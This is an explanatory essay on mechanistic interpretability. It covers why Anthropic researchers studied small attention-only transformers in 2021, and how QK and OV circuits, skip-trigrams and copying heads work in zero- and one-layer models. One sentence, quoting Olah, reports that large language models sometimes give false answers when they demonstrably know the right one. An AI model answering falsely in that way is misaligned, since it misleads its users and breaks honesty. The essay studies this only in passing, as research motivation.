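# Small attention-only transformers in interpretability: why researchers started with them and what came of it

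## Transformers and mechanistic interpretability before 2021

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights and intermediate values and try to recover the procedure it learned. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to trying to turn a compiled binary back into readable source code. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that researchers must back their claims by intervening on the network's internals, for instance by deleting a part and seeing what changes.

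Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, were motivated by safety. Developers kept discovering behaviours in large language models, some of them harmful, years after training them. But the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had at most two layers, and lacked one of the two components of a standard transformer layer. Researchers have argued ever since about whether anything learned from such models applies to large ones. Following that argument requires some knowledge of how a transformer works, and of a hypothesis from earlier research on image classifiers.

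### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation. The original version had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Later language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 keep only the decoder. Given a stretch of text, a decoder-only model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

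A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list (GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries). The text "The kettle boiled, so Ana lifted the" becomes eight tokens if each word is one token and so is the comma. An embedding matrix supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the full-sized GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), each vector has 12,288 numbers. Most designs also add a signal for each token's position, so that the model can use word order.

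The model now has eight vectors, one per position, and every later step adds to them. A layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. For one standard layer:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

GPT-3 does this 96 times, so the final vector at each position is the original embedding plus everything the layers added there, though a rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum a little. This additive form is useful for interpretability because researchers can ask how much of a prediction came from one particular component.

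The attention layer moves information between positions. At the outset, the vector at the final "the" contains nothing about kettles. An attention layer has several heads running in parallel, and each head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at "the" encodes what sort of token would be relevant there. The key at "kettle" encodes what "kettle" has to match against. The value at "kettle" is the content that the head will carry over if the match is good. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

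Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values for all positions. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and a large dot product means a good match. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key vector, stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the scaled scores at "the" were 3 for "kettle", 1 for "Ana" and 0 for "lifted", with the rest negligible, the weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, and one more learned matrix converts the average into something it can add to the residual stream at "the". In a decoder the scores for later positions get set to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero; otherwise the model could read off the very token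 it has to predict.

After attention comes the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron; Vaswani and colleagues called it a feed-forward network):

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the original model, W₁ expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, each of which is a neuron. The max replaces any negative value with zero, and W₂ brings the result back down to 512. An MLP layer applies this function to each position separately. When it processes "the", it has no direct access to "kettle", so attention must have brought in any information it uses from elsewhere in the text.

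The MLP layer is also nonlinear, which makes it harder to interpret. Two consecutive linear steps can be combined by multiplying their matrices, and a researcher can read the product directly. The max between the MLP's linear steps prevents this, because which neurons are on depends on the input, so no single matrix describes what the layer does. Attention also has a nonlinearity, the softmax, but it only affects the attention weights. Once those are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of what it reads.

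MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, leaving aside embeddings. This follows from the parameter counts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). With a residual stream d numbers wide and the usual proportions, a layer has about 4d² weights in attention and 8d² in the MLP.

At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at "the" into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If "kettle" got 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. Training adjusts all the matrices to reduce the average loss over a large body of text. Nobody specifies what each head or neuron should do, so it takes research to find out what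 they do.

### Two senses of in-context learning

A word like "kettle" is easier to predict if it has already occurred in the text. More generally, a model predicts the next token better when it has more preceding text. Kaplan and colleagues measured this as loss falling with position in the context. In this sense, in-context learning is just the improvement in prediction from early tokens to late ones.

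Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" in a narrower sense. They gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a task, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and had it complete the next example without changing its weights. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, its accuracy was 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

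Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared these two meanings and chose the loss-based one for their own work because it does not depend on which tasks the experimenter picks. They acknowledged that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. Loss can fall along a document because names recur, or because the text has turned out to be a contract, even if the model has no task to perform. Olsson and colleagues report that the two measures go together on average. However, a mechanism that explains most of the fall in loss need not explain how a model learns to translate from a handful of examples, and much of the later disagreement is about this distinction.

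### The Circuits work on image classifiers

Anthropic's researchers adapted their approach to language models from earlier work on vision models. In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits series in the online journal *Distill*. The researchers, then at OpenAI, mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons and the weights between them, rather than seeking one simple explanation for the whole network.

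They claimed that many neurons respond to something a person can name. Their best-documented case is a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Images generated to excite these neurons contained curves, rotating a curve shifted the response from one member of the family to the next, and the weights feeding each detector formed the shape of the curve it detects. They also set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the account were wrong.

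Olah and colleagues called a group of such features, together with the weights connecting them, a circuit. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. Another circuit has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, each inhibiting the other, and a later stage merges the two. Some neurons were harder to interpret because they responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. These "polysemantic" neurons later proved a much bigger obstacle in language models.

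The claim by Olah and colleagues that matters most for small models is universality, the idea that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They found curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV1. They described this evidence as anecdotal. It covered a couple of simple features, and they had not yet done the test they proposed, which was to find matching features over several layers of many models and show that the same weights connect them.

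"Zoom In" uses a comparison with biology to explain why universality matters. Biologists can study cells in general because species share the same organelles. If each species had its own, biologists would have to pick a few important species and study those. Similarly, strong universality would permit something like a periodic table of visual features. Without it, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and hope that these "stop changing every year".

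Research that starts with small models depends even more on this recurrence. A two-layer language model is not important in itself, so taking it apart is useful only if its parts also appear in models that people use. The vision evidence did not quite establish that kind of recurrence. AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 differ a lot in depth and design, but both are complete image classifiers, and neither is a version of the other with a major component removed.

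Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations also converge. They judge that recurring features and circuits support the weak form, and that the evidence for the strong form has proved fragile. The small-model strategy needs only the weak form, because a head that performs the same operation in a large model counts as a success even if it is in another layer and has different weights. But weak universality does not establish how much of the large model's behaviour the shared algorithm accounts for.

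### Language models up to 2020

Many researchers were already studying the insides of language models by then, but they mostly took a different approach. Attention was the obvious place to look because attention weights directly show which tokens a head draws on. Vaswani and colleagues had noted in 2017 that many heads seemed to follow sentence structure. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested that idea on BERT, a Google transformer that fills in missing words and, unlike GPT, uses context from both sides.

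Clark and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a parser, taking the word that received the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction. One head linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, where always choosing the next word scored 51.7%. Another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best fixed position. Four heads put most of their attention on the previous token. No head did well at syntax overall; the best scored 34.5%, against 26.3% for a trivial baseline.

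The same study contains a good reason to distrust attention maps. Over half the attention in BERT's middle layers went to a separator marker that carries no meaning, and Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would change the output very little. They suspected that a head attends to the marker when its usual function does not apply. A large attention weight can therefore have little effect, and a map of weights does not show what a head moves or how that content affects the output. Other researchers were arguing in 2019 over whether attention explains a model's behaviour at all.

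Another approach was probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic only when researchers then intervene on what it found.

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied a method called the "logit lens" to GPT-2. The method takes the residual stream partway through the model and applies the unembedding directly, skipping the remaining layers. On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, this gave readable results. Early layers often produced nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, a fairly good candidate appeared somewhere in the middle, and later layers refined it. nostalgebraist warned that the method shows only part of what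 the vectors contain. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that it also fails to produce plausible predictions on other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the word "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers, which puzzled nostalgebraist because the full phrase was already in the input. The logit lens could show the layer at which the answer appeared, but not which heads had found the earlier "plasma" and copied it. Identifying those heads would take the sort of weight-by-weight analysis that Olah and colleagues had done for InceptionV1, and as late as December 2021 Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for language models.

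## Why Anthropic's researchers began with attention-only models in 2021

Chris Olah led the work on InceptionV1 at OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic, where he switched to language models. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that the largest circuit he and his collaborators had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. This gap scared him more than any other objection to his research programme, though he put the odds of overcoming it at better than even.

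In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues, with Olah leading the project, published their work on much smaller models. They trained transformers with zero, one and two attention layers and no MLP layers. A zero-layer model can use only the current token to predict the next one. One layer of attention lets it use earlier tokens too, and with a second layer, heads can use the output of heads in the first. Most of the models were still as wide as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Two such layers contain about 4.7 million attention weights.

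### The case for small models

The argument starts from the premise that modern language models are too large and complicated to study first, which few people would have disputed in 2021. Olah favored small pieces mainly because they let researchers tell when an explanation is wrong. He told 80,000 Hours that neural networks are easy to misunderstand, but that researchers can check objectively what is going on in a small enough piece. He called this an "epistemic foundation" and admitted that researchers would struggle later to build from the pieces to an account of a large network. Neel Nanda, one of Elhage's co-authors, similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that it is hard to make progress on a complex system without really understanding some part of it.

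Even a two-layer transformer may be too large to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the Center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 and failed. By that standard the 2021 models were far too large, and Hilton thinks the field has invested too little in fully understanding slightly complex models. But Elhage and colleagues had a looser goal, which was to find "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" that they could then apply to bigger models. A partial understanding of the small models is enough for that if the patterns they contain recur in the bigger ones.

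The case for starting with attention-only models depends mostly on whether their circuits recur in full transformers. The vision work gave some reason to expect this, and so does the transformer's design. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a head in layer 40 can in principle read the original token embeddings, or something that a head in layer 3 wrote, despite dozens of MLP layers in between. This makes circuits of only attention heads possible in a full transformer, but doesn't establish that training produces them. Elhage and colleagues reported that it does, and left most of the evidence to a second paper.

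An attention head found in an attention-only model may not exist in ordinary transformers. Anthropic trained its attention-only models from scratch without MLP layers, rather than removing those layers from a large model, so some heads may have learned to do work that MLP layers do in an ordinary model.

A framework for analyzing transformers can be applied to large models more safely than a particular pattern found in small ones. Nanda told AXRP that he considered the findings about the toy models secondary to having a principled way of breaking a transformer down. Part of that framework is algebra that holds for any attention head. In GPT-3, as in a one-layer model, one set of weights determines where a head attends (the QK circuit) and a separate set determines how attending there affects the output (the OV circuit). Because the algebra holds for any attention head, it was bound to apply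 to large models, so the fact that it does is no evidence that they learn the same algorithms as small ones.

Olah also believed that large models are qualitatively different from small ones, which is in tension with starting small. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he used this difference to justify Anthropic's plan to train large models. His example was that some of the largest language models give false answers to questions when they demonstrably have the right answer. Researchers cannot observe this in small models, which struggle to produce anything coherent. Starting small is compatible with his view if new behaviour in large models comes from familiar parts in greater numbers or new arrangements, but studying small models cannot show that it does.

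### Why attention came before MLPs

Elhage and colleagues gave several reasons for dropping the MLP layers. One was that attention was new, since the vision model InceptionV1 has neurons but no attention heads. Olah described MLP layers to 80,000 Hours as regular network layers with neurons "like anything else", and expected to find a language model's features there. Attention heads required a new way of thinking. This suggests a sensible order of work, in which researchers first develop methods for attention heads and then apply what they learned from vision models to the MLP layers.

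Attention-only models were also easier to analyze mathematically. Elhage and colleagues said that looking at attention in isolation allowed an "especially elegant" treatment. The softmax in attention is nonlinear, but researchers can record the attention patterns on one run and hold them fixed. In a model without MLPs, the contributions of different components to the output then add up. This is no longer true when the model has MLP neurons. Suppose one head contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. A neuron that computes max(0, x) outputs 1, but applying the same function to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. There is therefore no straightforward way to say how much of the output came from each head.

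Anthropic's researchers also started with attention-only models because attention was easier to study. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers, and wrote that they focused on attention heads because they "got a lot more early traction" there. When the host of the podcast AXRP asked why they had left MLPs out, Nanda replied that the goal had been to understand attention, and added that "MLPs are really hard".

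This lack of success undercuts the division of labour, because attention would have been the one missing piece only if the methods from vision had worked on MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw theoretical reasons for optimism. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with individual neurons, and a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so features should be less crowded. But in practice they found it much harder to form hypotheses about what these neurons did. The exception was neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

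By the end of 2021, the team had two components to explain, attention and MLP layers, and was making progress on attention. Publishing on attention first was a reasonable start, but it is not evidence that attention is the more important half of a transformer, or that MLP layers would become easier to explain once attention was understood.

In February 2023, Olah added a note to the paper by Elhage and colleagues in which he again named MLP layers as its biggest weakness. He also wrote that his team was relieved to learn that other researchers had found typical neurons in language models hard to interpret too. More recently, Cammarata, a co-author of the InceptionV1 work, has challenged the idea that neurons are inherently so difficult. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames the early trouble with InceptionV1 on weak tools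 and fixable faults in the network's design, and maintains that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the obstacle was temporary, but researchers still faced it with the tools they had in 2021.

### Less than a third of the parameters

Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLP layers "a major weakness of our work". They said that without studying these layers, researchers can understand less than one third of a standard transformer's parameters.

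The third comes from counting weights. With a residual stream d numbers wide, attention has four d × d matrices per layer, for queries, keys, values and outputs, and the MLP has two matrices of 4d² weights each. That is 4d² against 8d², so attention's share is one third whatever the width. GPT-3's 96 layers, at 12d² each with d = 12,288, contain

96 × 12 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion

weights. About 58 billion are in attention and 116 billion in MLPs. The token embeddings add roughly 0.6 billion, bringing the total close to the published 175 billion.

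The figure is less than a third because many attention heads read what MLP layers have written, and nobody can fully explain such a head without knowing what the MLP contributed. Elhage and colleagues did not estimate how much lower the figure is, but it could be much lower. In GPT-3, only the first attention layer is certain to read a residual stream free of MLP output, and it has about 0.6 billion weights, or 0.35% of the total in the layers. Whether a head in a later layer can be explained without the MLPs depends on which parts of the stream it uses.

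A few attention heads could also account for much of an ability while containing a tiny fraction of the weights. Elhage and colleagues believed roughly this about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The one-third figure therefore limits the share of the parameters that researchers could hope to understand, but it doesn't show how much of a large model's behaviour depends on those parameters.

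### Biases, layer normalisation and position

Elhage and colleagues also made simplifications that they considered superficial, such as ignoring biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. This loses nothing, because one can fold the biases into the weights by adding a dimension that always equals one.

The toy models used layer normalisation, but the equations leave it out. At each position, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that can merge into the neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the input, but it rescales the whole vector by a single number. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledged, this rescaling makes routes through different sets of layers hard to compare, so the mathematics of their models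 is only nearly exact.

The toy models' handling of position seems a less harmless simplification. They add a position signal only when computing queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream. The original transformer adds it to the embeddings, so any head can read it and move it between tokens. Elhage and colleagues noted that this makes further algorithms possible, including a second way of building an induction head. A larger model with that design could therefore behave just like a toy model while using a different algorithm.

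### Large models behind the scenes, and the option of GPT-2

Anthropic's researchers had already studied large models before they published their work on attention-only ones, so it oversimplifies the history to say that they started with the simplest models and worked up. Elhage and colleagues note in their author contributions that experiments on large models had informed the framework. Catherine Olsson, a co-author, had carefully characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. The team had also seen many induction heads in large models, and they said the toy models served mainly to illustrate and support their theory. *Transformer Circuits*, a post announcing the work on the forum LessWrong, discusses accompanying videos that compared how much small and large models gain from context. One of the researchers wrote in the comments that a second paper was under way.

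The researchers therefore had grounds for thinking that what they were describing in small models also existed in large ones. This makes it harder to credit the small models with successful predictions, since a pattern already seen in large models is not a prediction about them. Induction heads may be an exception. Nanda recalled on AXRP that the team found the circuit in two-layer attention-only models and then discovered that it occurred in every transformer they examined.

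Anthropic's researchers could have begun with GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had already released. Its smallest version has 12 layers, with 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. Anything they found there would already be known to occur in an ordinary language model with MLPs, though they would still have to check whether it occurs in much larger models.

Even GPT-2 is too deep for the complete account that Elhage and colleagues wanted. Their method, path expansion, multiplies out a model's layers into a sum of separate routes from input to output. With 12 heads per layer, a route can pass through any one head or skip them all, so it has 13 options at each layer. That makes 13 routes in a one-layer model and 169 in a two-layer model. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small give 13¹², or about 23 trillion, before counting any route through an MLP. Nanda agreed on the AXRP podcast that the full expansion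 is a combinatorial explosion and not reasonable to interpret, and said the aim was to find the routes that matter.

When a model has 169 routes, researchers can check them all and establish which ones they can ignore. In GPT-2, they have to pick a behaviour and look for the components that produce it. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later did this for one grammatical task in the smallest GPT-2. In a 2023 note, Olah credits them with describing a complex circuit of attention heads, but adds that they analysed it only on a narrow range of inputs.

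The small models also gave researchers an idea of what to look for. Clark and colleagues had found heads in BERT that attend to the previous token, but their attention maps did not show what those heads were for. In the two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw that induction heads depend on a previous-token head in the layer below. They argued that anyone looking at the two heads separately would totally misunderstand the role of the earlier one.

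Both approaches remained in use. By 2023 Nanda was building TransformerLens, a software library for reverse-engineering GPT-2. Anthropic's researchers still train very small models when they want to inspect individual weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) used a one-layer transformer to study connections between interpretable components that are useless or even harmful to the model. They had seen what looked like such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but had lacked a trained transformer in which they could identify specific ones and measure their effects.

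### Five tests of the choice

Elhage and colleagues described their goal as a foothold for future work and did not say what would count as success. Each question below follows from something they claimed or conceded, though they did not write the list themselves.

1. Do the same heads form in larger models? They said that induction heads do. To check this, researchers need a definition based on what a head does, which they can apply to a model of any size. A positive answer is the least that the strategy requires.

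2. Are those heads built in the same way? Two heads can behave alike and get there differently, as the second algorithm for induction shows. If the construction differs, the small model has taught researchers what to look for but has misled them about how it works.

3. Do the heads matter as much? In a two-layer attention-only model there is little else that could do the work. A large model has many more heads, and MLP layers besides, so an induction head could be present and contribute very little. Elhage and colleagues made a strong claim here, that induction heads appear to be a central driver of in-context learning in language models of all sizes. Researchers can test it by removing the heads and measuring what the model loses.

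4. Does the algebra survive the MLPs? The separation of a head into QK and OV circuits does, since it holds for any head. Writing the whole model as a sum of readable routes is another matter, because an MLP's output does not split into separate contributions from its inputs. Heads could recur everywhere and this method could still be of little use in a large model.

5. Can researchers add the MLPs to the account later? Elhage and colleagues sketched how this might go. In a one-layer model, the input to each neuron is a sum that they could expand as before, and the effect of the neuron's output on the logits is linear. What they lacked was neurons that they could interpret. If those never turned up, and nothing else took their place, most of a transformer's parameters would stay out of reach however well the attention heads transferred.

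## What zero-layer and one-layer models compute

A transformer with no layers has only the embedding matrix, W_E, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, which converts the current token's vector straight into logits. Elhage and colleagues write the whole model as

T = W_U W_E

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this product is a table of 50,000 by 50,000 numbers. Each column contains the logits that the model produces after one token.

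Training determines what goes into the table. Suppose that "Obama" follows "Barack" 90 times out of 100 in the training text. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of p, and we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, its average loss after "Barack" is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.33, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. The same reasoning applies to every token, so the best possible zero-layer model reproduces the bigram statistics of the training text, which are how often each token follows each other token. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, the ideal entries in the table are the logarithms of these frequencies, plus a constant for each column.

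A trained model can only approximate this table, because it has far fewer numbers than the table has entries. If each vector has 768 numbers, W_U and W_E together contain about 77 million, and the table has 2.5 billion entries. The model has to rely on many tokens having similar successors.

The product W_U W_E also appears in the equations of every larger transformer, where it describes the direct path from a token's embedding to the logits. Other parts of a larger model also predict some of the bigram statistics, especially those that follow from grammar. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps predict the rest, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The name "unembedding" is a little misleading, because if W_U simply undid W_E, the direct path would predict that every token repeats itself.

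### Multiplying out one attention layer

In a model with one attention layer, let x_j be the vector at position j, and A_ij the attention weight that position i gives to position j. Once the weights are known, everything else a head does is linear, so multiplying by the value matrix W_V, averaging, and multiplying by the output matrix W_O collapse into one formula:

output at position i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

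Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The symbol ⊗ is a tensor product. The matrix on its left mixes information across positions, and the matrix on its right acts on each position's vector separately. So A determines where information comes from, and W_O W_V determines what the head takes from there and how it writes it. W_O and W_V affect the result only through their product, written W_OV, so the value vector doesn't need to be studied separately. Neither do queries and keys, because W_Q and W_K affect the attention score between two positions only through the product W_QᵀW_K, written W_QK.

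Most descriptions of transformers stack up the results from all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. If one cuts that matrix into a block for each head, the result is a plain sum of separate head outputs. The whole one-layer model is then

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

where Id is the identity, which leaves things as they are. Reading from right to left, the model embeds every token, adds the output of each head to the residual stream, and unembeds the total. Multiplying out the brackets gives

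T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

Path expansion splits a one-layer model with 12 heads into 13 routes, which are the direct path and one route through each head.

Each head's term contains two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of attending to each source token on the logit of each possible next token. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between each pair of tokens before the softmax. It leaves out the position signal, though Elhage and colleagues found a few heads that attended mainly by position, including one that looked at the current or previous token. Multiplying the matrices out is useful because a person can recognise tokens, whereas an individual entry in W_V relates two internal dimensions whose meanings nobody knows in advance.

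### Holding the attention pattern fixed

The expanded equation is not linear in the tokens, because A depends on them through the softmax. Elhage and colleagues get around this by freezing the attention patterns, which means reusing the ones recorded on an earlier run. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation.

Take the text "keep it in", and suppose that at "in" a head gives weights of 0.8 to "keep", 0.1 to "it" and 0.1 to "in" itself. In a model with only this head, the logits for the next token are

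direct(in) + 0.8 · OV(keep) + 0.1 · OV(it) + 0.1 · OV(in)

where OV(keep) is the column for "keep" in the head's OV circuit. If that column has a 3 in the row for "mind", then "keep" has added 2.4 to the logit of "mind". A researcher can split up the whole prediction this way, with nothing left over.

The breakdown is exact only for the text that produced the attention pattern. If "bear" replaces "keep", the frozen formula swaps in OV(bear) but leaves its weight at 0.8, while an actual run would compute new weights. If "bear" got only 0.3, the weights on the other tokens would have to total 0.7 instead of 0.2, so their contributions would change even though the tokens stayed the same.

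### Reading skip-trigrams from the weights

Together, the two circuits describe patterns of three tokens. If "in" attends strongly to "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind", then the head makes "mind" more likely to follow "in" whenever "keep" appears earlier. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can be skipped between "keep" and "in". They describe a one-layer attention-only model as a bigram model combined with one skip-trigram model for each head.

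Elhage and colleagues find skip-trigrams by picking a source token and looking up its largest entries in both tables. The QK circuit shows which current tokens attend to the source token most, and the OV circuit shows which next tokens the source token promotes most. Some of the results take outside knowledge to interpret. For example, one skip-trigram links "Israel" and a later "K" to the next token "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing such fragments into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. Other patterns reflect how the tokenizer splits up computer code, where a single token may stand for a certain depth of indentation.

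The tables are easy to misread. Softmax normalizes scores within each position's row, so a QK score of 5 for "in" and a score of 5 for "at" need not produce the same attention weight, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put the scores on a common scale. An entry of zero can also mislead, because another head may already produce the same effect.

### Why "keep … in mind" also promotes "keep … in bay"

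English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", and a head that learns both learns two wrong ones as well. Suppose that "in" and "at" each give "keep" a weight of 0.8, and that attending to "keep" adds 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Then the head's contributions are:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| "at" | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |

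An increase of 2.4 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 11 if the other logits stay the same. The incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" get the same increase as the correct ones, "keep … at bay" and "keep … in mind".

Adjusting the numbers doesn't fix this. If "at" gives "keep" a weight of only 0.4, the whole bottom row falls to 1.2, including the correct "at bay". If "keep" adds less to "bay", the whole right-hand column falls. The head can scale a row or a column but cannot change one cell on its own, because the current token affects only the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues express this as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the source, b the current token and c the next one. They often saw such errors in the expanded weights and called them bugs, though they thought the compromise was probably good for the model overall.

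The rest of the model can partly correct this error. The direct path could subtract 2.4 from the logit for "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, whether or not "keep" has appeared. A second head could attend to "keep" only from "in" and lower the logit for "bay", but that would use some of the head's capacity. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors increase the loss, and left open whether they persist in larger models.

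Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, propose changing the architecture instead. In their "HyperAttention", the current token attends to pairs of tokens rather than single ones. Their example is "keep the deadline in", where the pair "keep" and "deadline" can promote "mind". This isn't very convincing, because "keep the deadline at bay" is also good English, and the pair's output would be the same after "at" as after "in", so it would promote "mind" there too. But their definition also lets the current token be a member of the pair, so a model could solve the problem by storing one output for "keep" with "in" and another for "keep" with "at". The number of comparisons in HyperAttention grows with the cube of the text's length instead of the square, unless one uses an approximation such as the one they suggest.

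### Heads that copy

Elhage and colleagues found that most of the heads they examined in one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, a crude form of in-context learning. When a head attended to a token, it raised that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuit restricted copying to places where the token was a plausible continuation.

One kind of copying comes from the tokenizer. The name "Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph, without the space, it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This resembles what an induction head does, but the model has to learn it separately for each such name. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that to do this for any repeated token,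 a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can.

Looking for copying by hand is slow, so Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit to detect it automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an OV circuit, an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, the combination might give plural words positive weights and singular words negative ones, so that attending to plural words raises the logits of plural words. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, along with many complex ones, so a head is unlikely to have overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues by chance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads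 in their one-layer model were copying, which agreed with their inspection of the weights.

The test also takes little compute. An OV circuit has billions of entries, but it passes through a head only 64 dimensions wide, so at most 64 of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Multiplying the same matrices in a different order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues, and a computer can find them almost instantly.

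Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in using positive eigenvalues as a test for copying: a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even if attending to some token makes that token less likely. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, and attending to "cat" changes the logit of "cat" by −1 and that of "dog" by +2, while attending to "dog" changes "cat" by −4 and "dog" by +5. The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the head passes the test, but it doesn't copy "cat". Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average, because their sum always equals the sum of each token's effect on its own logit (here −1 + 5 = 4).

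Two other measures gave similar results. Most tokens raised their own logits, and Elhage and colleagues also considered counting how often a token promotes itself more than any other. None of these measures settles what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, the researchers often saw heads that carried over some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying, though not of individual tokens.

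### In what sense anyone understands such a model

Elhage and colleagues concluded, with qualifications, that they fully understood one-layer attention-only models. They compared their understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression or knowing what it means to query a large database. There was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the tables contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

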